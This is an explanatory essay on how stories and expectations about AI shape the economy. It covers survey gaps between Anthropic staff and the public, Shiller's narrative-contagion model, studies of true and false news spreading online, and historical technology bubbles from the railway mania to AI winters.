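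It does count against the idea that outdated models explain the gap, since the public should then have rated today's AI lower than the staff did. However, 26% of US adults who use AI at work said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of staff. Sacher and colleagues think the two groups have similar theories of the labour market but different experience of what AI can do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

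The samples differ in ways that affect the numbers, and *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, gives the details. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, while Anthropic itself polled 1,334 of its employees. Half of the public sample answered about 2027 and half about 2030, but all the staff answered about 2030. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public sample answered "don't know", and the analysis left those answers out. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%.

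Anthropic also has an interest in the result. If insiders expect far more from AI than everyone else, they seem to know something others don't, which is good publicity for a company selling AI. The raw gap is probably real, since it is much too large for differences in sampling to explain, but its cause is less clear. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and employees work every day with its newest models. Self-selection and better information would each produce such a gap, and a single survey of current staff cannot separate them.

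Repeating the survey may help show whether the staff simply see new capabilities earlier. If they do, public expectations should move towards theirs as those capabilities reach everyone. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%, from 39% a month earlier. Random sampling alone would not normally produce a change that large, but one month is a short time, and a volunteer panel's answers can shift for other reasons.

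Even if the staff are right about what AI can do, they could be wrong about its impact. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, and the median result for growth in US output in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for more of that difference than any other factor. Those savings reach the economy only when firms reorganise around them, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to happen slowly. Another Anthropic study, reported in March by Fortune (2026), found a gap between the work AI could do and the work it was doing.

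The public's answers are hardly complacent, since the US economy normally grows by 2% to 3% a year. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports in its annual index that 64% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. People can therefore expect less of AI than experts do and still expect it to do more harm.

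## The view that stories change the economy whether or not they are true

Someone who expects AI to take their job may put off buying a car, even if the evidence for that is weak. If enough people do the same, car makers sell fewer cars and lay off workers, who lose their jobs because of a story about AI even though no machine replaced them.

The Yale economist and Nobel laureate Robert Shiller called the study of how popular stories affect the economy "narrative economics". He set out the idea in his January 2017 presidential address to the American Economic Association and expanded it in a 2019 book of the same name. The address, *Narrative Economics* (Shiller, 2017), described a recession as a time when many people decide to spend less, making do with old furniture or postponing a new business. Economists usually explain such decisions by interest rates, incomes and earlier falls in spending.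 Shiller thinks the stories people tell each other are sometimes the main reason a recession is severe. In 2026 he applied the idea to fears about AI and jobs in an essay.

### Why stories return, change and cluster

Shiller defines a narrative as a short, easily told account of events that people like to pass on because it stirs listeners' emotions or seems to serve the tellers' own interests. It may have obvious flaws, since few tellers have researched it. The claim that AI has broken RSA fits this definition well, and "AI can now do a day's work" might too, but METR's fitted curve of success rates against task length does not.

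People also use stories as scripts. When they don't know how to behave, they may do what someone in a story did. Feelings can also carry over from one subject to another. Shiller, Goetzmann and Kim found that the investors they surveyed thought a stock market crash more likely if an earthquake had struck within 30 miles of them in the previous 30 days.

The fear that machines will take people's work has returned many times. A review of Shiller's 2019 book by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeats its example of an 1876 calculation in the Philadelphia Inquirer that seven tons of coal could make as much thread as 70,000 women. The fear came back in the Great Depression, and after the Second World War people attached it to automation and AI. Shiller suggests that it may have contributed to several American recessions between 1957 and 2001. A version about machine learning peaked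 around 2016 without doing any economic damage, so the same basic story can be popular without having much effect.

Stories change as people retell them, and a small change can make an old idea catch on. Shiller's main example is the Laffer curve, which relates tax rates to tax revenue. A rate of zero raises nothing, and neither does a rate of 100%, because nobody would work, so above some point a tax cut should raise revenue. Adam Smith had written in the eighteenth century that taxes could discourage work, and the US Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon used a similar argument to cut taxes in the 1920s. The economist Arthur Laffer reputedly drew the curve in 1974, but it became famous only after the journalist Jude Wanniski published an article in 1978 that described Laffer sketching it on a napkin over a steak dinner with Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld. Laffer could not remember the event.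 Newspaper mentions of the curve peaked in 1981, the year after Ronald Reagan won the presidency on a promise of tax cuts.

The napkin made the argument memorable, but Wanniski offered no data to show that American taxes were above the point where cuts would pay for themselves.

Shiller also thinks stories spread in groups. A new story can remind people of an old one on the same subject, and each makes the other easier to believe and repeat. A report of layoffs at a software company, for example, is more interesting to someone who has just read that AI writes code. Politicians, advertisers and others with something to gain adjust their stories until one catches on.

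### The contagion model

To describe how a story spreads, Shiller borrows equations that W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published in 1927 for epidemics. Let S be the share of people who have not heard the story, I the share who are telling it, and R the share who have stopped telling it. The three shares add up to one and change over time as follows:

dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

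The contagion rate c is the number of new tellers each teller would create per day if nobody else had heard the story. Only a share S of the people a teller meets haven't heard it, so new tellers appear at the rate cSI. Tellers lose interest or forget at the rate r, so the average teller continues for 1/r days.

Suppose c is 0.5 and r is 0.25 a day. Each teller then passes the story to one new person every two days for four days, which makes two new tellers. This number, c/r, is the reproduction number. The number of tellers grows while cS is larger than r, so it peaks when S falls to r/c, or one half.

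The equations also give the size of the peak. If almost nobody has heard the story at the start, dividing the first equation by the third and solving gives S = e^(−2R). At the peak, S is one half, so R is about 0.35 and I is about 0.15, which means about 15% of people are telling the story. The spread ends when I returns to zero. R then satisfies R = 1 − e^(−2R), so R is about 0.80 and about 80% of people eventually hear the story.

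Now suppose that prompt correction makes people stop sooner. The table keeps c at 0.5 and changes only how long the average teller continues.

| r per day | Days of telling | Reproduction number | Telling at the peak | Hear it in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 15% | 80% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 1.5 | 6% | 58% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | never takes off | almost nobody |

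Cutting the time each person keeps telling the story from four days to two and a half, a reduction of less than 40%, more than halves the final audience, but only if the correction comes early. If the same cut comes only when the story is at its peak, about 66% of people still hear it, because half the population had already heard it by then.

These equations have no term for truth, so a true story and a false one with the same c and r reach the same number of people. Shiller concludes that an idea's lasting influence is "not testimony to its correctness". Truth can still matter indirectly, if people are less willing to repeat a claim they have seen refuted. In the model, a story also fades without being refuted, because its tellers run out of new listeners. People who stop talking about AI taking over office work, for instance, may be bored with the subject rather than convinced that the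 fear was wrong.

Researchers have adapted the model to stories. In one version, people who have stopped telling a story gradually become open to it again, so the story never quite disappears. The statistician David Bartholomew objected in 1982 to treating people who have stopped talking about an idea as if they had forgotten it. Someone may likewise stop mentioning a forecast about AI within a week and still choose a career because of it years later.

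### Do stories spread like diseases?

The number of people telling a story often rises and then falls, as the model predicts. Shiller cites a study of internet memes that fitted one version of the equations reasonably well, and newspaper mentions of the Laffer curve follow roughly the same pattern. But other processes can produce the same pattern. If a television programme tells a million viewers something and they gradually lose interest, talk about it also rises and falls, even if everyone first heard it from the programme.

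To tell the two processes apart, researchers have to know who got the story from whom. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, traced about a billion cases in which someone posted a link to a news story, video, image or petition on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. They matched each later post to an earlier one by someone the poster followed, and measured the average number of steps between all pairs of people in the resulting tree. That average is about 2 if everyone got the link from one account, and it grows as the link passes along longer chains of people.

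Almost none of the links spread far. About 99% of posts came from the people who introduced a link or from their immediate followers, and a link led on average to only 1.3 posts, including the original. That implies a reproduction number of roughly 0.2, far below the level at which a disease spreads. Only one case in 4,000 reached 100 posts. Even among images and videos with 10,000 posts or more, the median distance was below 3, so most of their popularity came from a few accounts with very large followings. Petitions depended more on people passing them along, with a median distance between 7 and 8.

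Goel and colleagues also compared how links grew in a sample of successful cases. The link that spread most by broadcast and the one that spread most from person to person had almost identical growth curves. A good fit between the equations and a graph of newspaper mentions is therefore weak evidence of contagion. Goel and colleagues then simulated the simplest version of the model, in which every item was equally infectious and no account had a huge following. It could not reproduce the mix of many failures and a few enormous successes. A version that included accounts with huge followings did better, but it still produced less variety in how items spread than they saw on Twitter.

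Tracing how a story spreads on social media has become harder since then. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that platforms such as X credit every repost to the original poster, so researchers have to guess how a post travelled from one user to the next. The errors grow with the size of the event, so the most popular stories are the hardest to trace.

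The RSA rumour looks more like a broadcast than an epidemic, since Musk's reply put it in front of a huge audience at once. In such cases the quickest correction would come from the account or newspaper that broadcast the story, and slowing its spread among ordinary people would do little. But Shiller cites marketing research that finds word of mouth more persuasive than other channels, and an old survey in which individual investors had talked to 20 people on average about a typical investment, while only 23% had done any analysis themselves. A broadcast may bring a story to people's attention and conversation may persuade them to act on it. The Twitter study cannot settle this, because it measured only posting and left out conversations at work and at home.

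### True and false stories

In the model, true stories have no advantage over false ones, but false stories might spread better in practice. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, examined about 126,000 chains of reposts on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Each began with a claim that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed. People were 70% more likely to repost a false claim than a true one, even after the researchers allowed for the poster's followers, activity and account age. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The most popular 1% of false chains reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000.

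Automated accounts did not explain the difference, since they sped up the spread of true and false claims equally. False claims differed more from what users had recently seen, and they drew more replies expressing surprise and disgust. Vosoughi and colleagues think that novelty is part of the explanation but do not claim to have proved it. The study compared true rumours with false ones, so it gives no reason to think that the average false post reaches more people than an ordinary news report.

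This finding seems to have changed in the retelling. The Cato Institute's review quotes Shiller's claim in his 2019 book that false stories had "six times the retweeting rate" of true ones. If his source was this study, he or someone before him merged the 70% difference in reposting and the sixfold difference in speed into a more striking claim.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, re-examined the claim that falsehood spreads differently from truth, passing through more people and going deeper into the network. False claims had larger chains of sharing, and larger chains tend to be deeper whatever they are about. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false chains of the same size, most of the difference in shape disappeared. They concluded that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in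 how infectious they are. In the model, a false story would have a higher infectiousness, c, but follow the same equations.

That corrects only one part of the 2018 result, because a higher c still means that more people hear the false claim. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) reports that some differences in how users share true and false rumours remain after controlling for the size of the chain. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, found that emotional wording accounts for some of the gap. If emotion and novelty make a story spread, a true story with both should spread well too. For example, the undisclosed weaknesses in deployed encryption are about as alarming as the false claim about RSA.

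Sharing a story is also different from believing it. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) compares passing on news to gossip, which people do for social reasons without caring much whether it is true. The contagion model cannot represent this distinction, because it treats everyone who catches a story as someone who spreads it. It counts a person who reposts a claim about AI as a joke as infected, but not a person who believes the claim and changes their savings plan without sharing it.

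### Evidence from company filings

Even a perfect account of how stories spread would not show that they change the economy. The Laffer curve may have helped Reagan cut taxes, or people may have repeated it because they already wanted tax cuts. Shiller acknowledged in 2017 that no controlled experiment had shown that changing narratives cause economic fluctuations, and a Cato Institute review quotes his later admission that there is "no final proof of causality". The reviewer adds that one can always find a narrative to fit past events. Economists also still disagree about what counts as an economic narrative, as *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025) notes. *Can LLMs Learn Macroeconomic Narratives from Social Media?* (2024), which extracts narratives from Twitter posts and uses them for prediction, criticises earlier tests for relying on broad correlations.

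The economists Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry have produced some of the best evidence that narratives affect behaviour, by comparing companies with each other. For *The Macroeconomics of Narratives* (2024), they studied about 100,000 of the annual reports, known as 10-Ks, that listed American companies must file with the financial regulator. They counted the words in each report from 1995 to 2018 that a standard financial dictionary classes as positive or negative. If the balance was more positive than in the median report, they classed the company as optimistic that year.

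Optimistic companies increased hiring faster than similar pessimistic ones. *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy* (Flynn and Sastry, 2025), a summary for an International Monetary Fund magazine, puts the difference at 2.6 percentage points a year. Estimates in the full paper range from about 2.2 to 3.6 points, depending on which factors they account for, such as productivity, debt and recent share returns.

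Flynn and Sastry found evidence against another explanation, that managers may write optimistically and hire more because they know something good is coming, such as a large order. If that were so, optimistic companies should do better afterwards, but their productivity grew no faster in the following years, and their share returns and profitability were worse. They were also more likely to forecast higher sales than they achieved. The effect on hiring was similar when Flynn and Sastry looked only at years when a chief executive died, fell ill or retired voluntarily, since such a change can alter how optimistic a company is without any news about its prospects.

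Optimism also appeared to spread between companies. When the share of optimistic companies was ten points higher, a given company was about three points more likely to be optimistic the next year. The effect was similar among companies in the same industry, and large companies seemed to have particular influence. Competitors may become optimistic together because business is good, so Flynn and Sastry controlled for past and future economic growth. In their strictest test, the effect fell to 2.4 points and was not statistically significant at the usual level. The evidence that optimism spreads is weaker than the evidence that it affects hiring.

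Comparing companies cannot show what happens when all of them become gloomy at once, so Flynn and Sastry used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. They estimated that falling optimism accounted for 32% of the drop in output in the early-2000s recession and 18% of the drop in 2007–2009. Over the whole period, it accounted for 19% of the variation in output.

These shares depend on how strongly one company's hiring raises demand for the others' products. Flynn and Sastry assume a multiplier of 1.96. They also consider 1.33, an estimate from other research. By their approximate formula, this lower multiplier would cut both recession figures by about a third. The remaining effect would still be substantial, but harder to separate from the other problems in a recession.

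Their measure captures the tone of a report more than a story with characters and a plot, and the paper leaves out households, which do most of the spending. Peter Andre and colleagues asked more than 10,000 American households and 100 academic experts to explain a surge in inflation, and found that the households' explanations varied widely and were coarser than the experts', according to the Norwegian School of Economics' *Narratives About the Macroeconomy* (2026). A model in which one story spreads through a population is a simplification even when everyone is discussing the same event.

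The results also may not carry over to AI. Between 1995 and 2018, optimistic companies usually hired more people. A company that is optimistic about AI today may expect to need fewer workers, so its optimism could go with slower hiring and more spending on computers. Flynn and Sastry mention in their summary that companies seem to copy peers that start talking up AI, but their hiring estimate covers optimism in general.

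In their model, optimism can make people better off even when it is unfounded, and the gain equals that from a 1.3% subsidy on production. The likely reason is that companies in the model charge high mark-ups and so produce too little, and optimism pushes them to produce more.

### Promises that become targets

A story can also change what companies and governments do without persuading them. Sociologists of technology have described this since the 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Two of its founders, the Dutch researchers Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, traced how a promise about a technology becomes a requirement.

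Researchers say that a technology could achieve something, partly to attract money and colleagues. If funding bodies and competitors take the promise seriously, it becomes part of research programmes and industry plans. A company that ignores it then has to explain why, and a laboratory that misses the target appears to have failed. People who doubted the promise may still work towards it because they expect everyone else to.

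The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. Chip makers and their suppliers later used the prediction as a timetable, since a company that planned for slower progress would release its chips later than its competitors. The prediction was partly self-fulfilling because companies worked to meet it.

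*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, a 2006 review by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente, describes expectations as "performative", meaning that they bring about changes as well as describing the future. A shared expectation attracts investment, guides what different groups work on and gives them roles. The reviewers also observe that the people closest to the research are often less certain about a technology than those further away. Anthropic's staff do not fit this pattern neatly, because they expect far more of AI than the public does.

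Now that Anthropic and OpenAI have set themselves a date for replacing vulnerable encryption, their suppliers have a reason to meet it, and customers can ask other companies why theirs is later, even if none of them knows what the undisclosed weaknesses are. Talk of an AI race between companies may have a similar effect, since an executive who thinks the race is foolish still has to consider what competitors who believe in it will do.

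This kind of influence is harder to correct than a rumour, because a manager who learns that a target is unrealistic may still face competitors and a government committed to it. However, the evidence comes mostly from case studies of technologies that attracted a lot of attention, so it shows how promises came to influence particular industries but not how often promises fail to do so.

A promise also works only if effort can bring the promised thing closer. Chip makers could make components smaller by spending more on research, but believing the rumour could not have factored RSA-2048 that weekend. Sometimes a belief may even make the predicted outcome less likely. If enough students had accepted Hinton's forecast and avoided radiology, hospitals would have run short of radiologists. Some hospitals might then have bought more AI, bringing his forecast closer, and others would have raised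 salaries and drawn students back.

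## The view that technology booms pay off even when their stories are wrong

When exaggerated reports about a new technology persuade thousands of people to invest, the railway lines or cables built with their money can still be useful after the investors have lost their savings. Some people who study past booms conclude that the exaggeration has a use, because accurate forecasts would not have raised the money.

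### The case for productive bubbles

A technology bubble is a rise in investment and prices around a new technology beyond what its later earnings justify, followed by a fall. The best-known optimistic account of bubbles is in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) by Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological change. She counts five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century, and regards AI as part of the fifth, in information technology, which began in the 1970s. Each went through an installation phase, when investors overspent and share prices soared and crashed, but the spending paid for infrastructure, such as railways and electricity grids, that the whole economy later used. *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (The Irish Times, 2025) quotes her as saying, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash." She doesn't think a golden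 age follows automatically, because earlier ones also needed governments to restrain powerful companies and support people who lost their jobs.

According to the economist William Janeway, speculators are useful because they have repeatedly funded technologies that may transform the economy. Nobody can calculate the return on such a technology, so cautious investors stay away. In *Pinpointing The AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals*, Janeway (2025) judges a bubble by what investors buy and how they pay for it. A bubble in something that can raise productivity may leave a benefit, while a housing bubble like that of 2004–07 leaves little. The losses mostly stop with the investors if they used their own money, but if they borrowed, the losses spread to lenders and can cause a financial crisis.

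Suppose a railway costs £100 million to build and will earn its owners £60 million over its life, in today's money. It will also save other people £80 million by making coal cheaper and helping factories reach more customers. The country would gain £40 million from the railway, but investors with an accurate forecast would not build it, because they would lose £40 million. If an exaggerated story convinces them that they will earn £150 million, they will build it. If the railway saved other people only £20 million, the same story would leave the country £20 million poorer.

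The argument therefore depends on how much people other than the investors gain, which is hard to measure even afterwards, and on what else the money would have paid for. *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of William Quinn and John Turner's history of bubbles, mentions two further benefits. A bubble can encourage people to start companies, and later inventors can build on the technology those companies develop.

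### The railway mania of the 1840s

*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, describes how private individuals provided nearly all the money for the British railway mania of the 1840s. Among them were Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. Companies needed Parliament's permission to make landowners sell, and Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Companies never built some of these lines. At the peak of construction in 1847 they spent about £44 million, when the whole national budget was about £50 million.

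Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway in 1845, which earned £6 million that year. Odlyzko infers from the plans that enthusiasts were counting on a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and on revenue of £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852. Those earnings would have been more than 10% of the country's output and as much as its total tax revenue. Actual railway revenue in 1852 was £15 million. It had grown by about 14% a year since 1845, which is fast for a large industry, but reaching £60 million by then would have required growth of about 39% a year.

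They could have worked this out at the time with ordinary arithmetic, and Odlyzko thinks success in the previous decade kept them from trying. Promoters in the 1830s had hired "traffic takers" to count the goods and passengers on existing roads and canals and estimate a railway's revenue from those counts. Their forecasts proved remarkably good. The railway mania of the 1830s was about half as large, and it appeared to have collapsed until its lines opened and made money. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls it a wildly speculative mania that was profitable for investors. People who had ignored the sceptics in the 1830s had done well, so the sceptics of the 1840s had trouble persuading anyone. Many of these later sceptics also misunderstood the danger, and their warnings may even have increased investment.

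Charlotte Brontë's shares in one railway were issued at £50 and once reached £120, but were worth only £20 by the end of 1849. She thought herself lucky compared with the thousands who had almost lost their livelihoods. Investors kept paying for construction long after they had stopped expecting to get rich, because a finished line would at least earn something. Lawyers profited, as an American commentator had predicted at the height of the mania.

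Yet the enthusiasts were right about how large the railways would become. Britain had about 24,000 miles of track in the early 1920s, and revenue in 1905, including Ireland's, was £109 million. But they expected this growth too soon, which was enough to ruin them, because at an interest rate of 5%, a pound received 25 years late is worth about 30 pence.

Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the railway mania benefited the British economy. Transport was so poor that the price of coal could double within a dozen miles of the mine. Competing companies built a wasteful network, but Odlyzko (2016) later judged that central planning in the 1840s would probably have done worse, because planners shared the same mistaken ideas about growth.

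Britain's railway boom is the best historical case for a productive bubble, but it does not show that Britain needed a bubble to build its railways. Governments elsewhere, including the United States, helped to pay for theirs, so a country could get a network without investors overestimating its profits. Nobody knows how many miles British investors would have financed if they had expected profits of £15 million.

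### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies raised money by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or in some versions every three or four months. In April 1998 a white paper from the US Department of Commerce attributed the figure to UUNET, then one of the largest operators of the internet's long-distance links. Odlyzko (2010) notes in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, that the department took the figure from another white paper, by the software company Inktomi, which credited UUNET's Mike O'Dell. The department had therefore lent official authority to one company's description of its own market.

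Others repeated the claim about traffic growth as common knowledge. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the federal communications regulator, wrote in a book that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, head of the fibre-optic company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that such growth proved the country could not lay enough fibre to meet demand. *Internet growth*, which Odlyzko wrote while working at the telephone company AT&T, gives both examples.

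Internet traffic did double every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996, as the public began to use the web. The US government had funded the main network and published its traffic figures until the end of 1994, but the private companies that took over mostly kept theirs secret. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated traffic using data from the companies and institutions that did release it. They found that traffic had doubled about once a year in the early 1990s and had returned to that rate by 1997.

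A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.6-fold in a year. Over three years it grows about 2,000-fold, compared with 8-fold for a quantity that doubles yearly. The table starts from Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate for December 1996 and applies the popular claim to it. The figures are in terabytes (trillions of bytes) a month on the main American networks.

| December | If traffic doubled every 100 days | Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate |
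|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 19,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 240,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 3 million | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 37 million | 20,000–35,000 |

By the end of 2000, the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months overstated traffic by a factor of at least 1,000. Anyone could have spotted the error without traffic data. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months since the end of 1994, each of the world's 500 million internet users would have been drawing 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most people connected through modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

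The psychology experiments with growing epidemics found that people underestimate exponential growth, but investors in 2000 overestimated it, possibly for a related reason. If few people can feel the difference between doubling every 100 days and doubling every year, both just sound "very fast", and a short spurt can be mistaken for a long trend. Sceptics also misjudged the internet. The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that its effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's.

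Odlyzko allowed that the myth had made many people realise they were dealing with a new kind of network, but a true report of yearly doubling would have had the same effect, since voice traffic was growing by only about 10% a year. He thought the myth had helped to inflate shares in optical networking companies, and perhaps technology shares generally. Companies spent about $100 billion on long-distance fibre in the United States, far more than demand justified. Laying more fibre did not bring customers sooner. When the operators of the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States tripled its capacity in late 1998, traffic spurted briefly and then kept growing at about 88% a year.

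But the fibre stayed in the ground, and later companies could use it cheaply. *The Benefits of Bubbles*, an article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, bases its optimism about AI on this example. It argues that the AI bubble will almost certainly burst too, but that some benefits will outlast it. The argument works better for cables than for the rest of the dot-com boom. In February 2000 the online retailer eToys was worth $7.7 billion, more than the shop chain Toys "R" Us, which took in as much money in a single day as eToys had in all of 1999. eToys closed in March 2001 and left no network for later companies to use.

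### Which technologies attract bubbles

The railways and the internet are famous because their booms were enormous, but finding out what causes bubbles also requires looking at technologies that never had one. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They read how newspapers of the day described each one and reconstructed share prices where they could. They later tested their explanation on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and keyhole surgery.

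Many important inventions caused no speculation. Goldfarb and Kirsch found none around insulin, although it transformed the lives of children with diabetes. But radio had an extreme boom, in which a share in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932.

Four conditions make a bubble more likely, in their account:

- Nobody knows which companies will profit from the technology, or how.
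- Investors can buy shares in companies whose fortunes depend on it, known as pure plays.
- A good story, often helped by a dramatic event, leads investors to similar beliefs. After Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public.
- Novices can easily buy in.

Cleveland and London illustrate the last condition. Both had Charles Brush's electric arc lamps, but in London a bubble seems to have delayed the technology it financed. Brush lit a square in Cleveland in 1879, and the wealthy local people who knew him financed his company and held on to their shares. In London, where companies were selling his system in 1882, even small investors could trade on the stock exchange, and they had two weeks to pay. Electrical companies there attracted £7 million in five months, and then share prices fell. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, the collapse helped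 gas companies obtain a law that slowed the spread of electric lighting, and London stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York were lit.

How often bubbles occur depends on the definition. In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues tested for rapid rises and falls in the share prices of the companies behind 51 major innovations. They found bubbles in about 73% of cases, according to the publisher's summary, *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (INFORMS, 2018). Goldfarb and Kirsch call a rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust" and reserve "bubble" for one that also had an identifiable story and an influx of novices.

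That choice weakens one of their conclusions, because stories and novices will always accompany bubbles if they are part of the definition. Testing whether those conditions accompany booms and busts in general is more informative. Even then, the researchers judged how good each story was after they knew how prices had moved. They admit that some bubbles their theory predicted never happened, and that no condition is necessary or sufficient. Their university's press release, *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2019), was less careful and presented the four conditions as separating wild speculation from reasonable risk "in every instance".

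A 2001 study gives cleaner evidence that a story alone can move a share price. The finance researchers Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau looked at 95 companies that switched to internet-style names, such as ones ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares rose about 74% more than market movements would predict. The gain did not fade soon afterwards, and it was about as large for companies that had little to do with the internet. In a follow-up covering the crash, Rau and other colleagues found that shares also rose when companies dropped the ".com".

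A switch to an internet name might signal a real change of plan, but in that case companies with real internet business should have gained more than the others. Many of the firms were small, so modest purchases could have moved their prices a long way. The result is a problem for the theory of productive bubbles, which assumes that speculators' money reaches people who build things. Investors put some of their money into these companies because of a new name. A company also receives nothing when investors trade its existing shares, and benefits only if it issues new shares while the price is high.

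### Does the hype cycle exist?

The technology consultancy Gartner offers the most popular version of the idea that disappointment comes before success. Since 1995 it has published charts on which expectations of a technology climb from an initial trigger to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rise slowly to a "plateau of productivity", when ordinary companies use the technology profitably. Each year its analysts place technologies along this curve and estimate how long each will take to reach the plateau.

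Gartner's hype cycle curve is easy to remember and has helped many people expect early excitement to fade, but it is a poor forecast. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the charts Gartner had published since 2000, which covered more than 200 technologies. About 50 appeared in just one year, and only a handful, such as cloud computing, moved along the curve roughly as predicted. In 2024 The Economist traced breakthrough technologies and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Many spread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that slumped never recovered.

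Both tests depend on judgements about what counts as excitement or widespread use, so the exact shares are uncertain. But a slump in enthusiasm clearly does not show that success is coming, and a company whose product has failed can always say it is in the trough.

### AI winters

AI has also had slumps, which researchers call "AI winters". In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated some 60 Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words, and its developers suggested that machine translation might be a solved problem within a few years. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding for it then nearly disappeared.

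In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British research council that nothing discovered in AI had "produced the major impact that was then promised". Funding shrank at most British universities. Another slump followed in the late 1980s, after companies had bought expert systems, which were programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and costly computers built to run them. Many of the programs proved expensive to maintain, and cheaper general-purpose machines overtook the specialized ones.

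On this account, each AI winter was a backlash against an exaggerated story. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarises the computer scientist James Hendler's more complicated explanation of the 1980s slump. American funding cuts in the 1970s took five to ten years to have their full effect, because approved projects continued. AI researchers meanwhile stopped counting expert systems as AI once industry was using them, so the field got little credit for their success. Cheap computers also disrupted the laboratories that had depended on owning expensive ones.

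Historians disagree about how severe the AI winters were. John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, described the ALPAC report as narrow, concerned mainly with American officials' need for translations from Russian, and pointed out that it recommended more money for research on language and computers. Thomas Haigh argued in 2023 that there was no general winter in the 1970s, because the field kept growing while particular programmes suffered, but he accepts that a bust followed the boom of the 1980s.

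The AI winters only partly fit the productive-bubble theory. Expert systems left useful methods behind, but the neural networks that underlie today's AI owe little to the investors of the 1980s. Researchers kept developing them while they were out of fashion, with some help from long-term public funding in Canada. Exaggeration also led to funding cuts for people who had made no extravagant promises, a harm that is missed when a boom is judged only by what it leaves behind, such as railway lines.

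### What the present boom shares with earlier ones

Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, argues that AI spending far ahead of AI revenue is neither unusual nor necessarily irrational, and calls the present build-out a productive bubble. At least three of Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble hold today. Nobody knows whether chip makers, AI developers or their customers will keep most of the profit. Investors can buy shares in companies that depend on AI, as they did during the RSA rumour, and there are plenty of compelling stories about the technology. Novice investors are harder to count, but anyone with a phone can try a chatbot, and people tend to invest in what they know. The conditions are a poor guide to timing, though. In 2019, when the book came out, Goldfarb already saw a bubble in machine learning (Maryland Today, *Exploring Bubble Trouble*).

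Tests of share prices are less alarming. Economists often look for a bubble by checking whether prices have grown explosively compared with earnings or dividends. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, show that the standard test gives false alarms when a technology with many uses is spreading, because expected profits then rise quickly for good reasons. After they removed an estimate of the technology's contribution, the dot-com boom still looked like a bubble, mainly from December 1999 to March 2000, but the AI rally of 2020–2025 did not. However, a boom can inflate the measures of technology they use, so their method may miss a real bubble. Railway investors lost their money because the revenue came too late, which a test of past prices would not have predicted.

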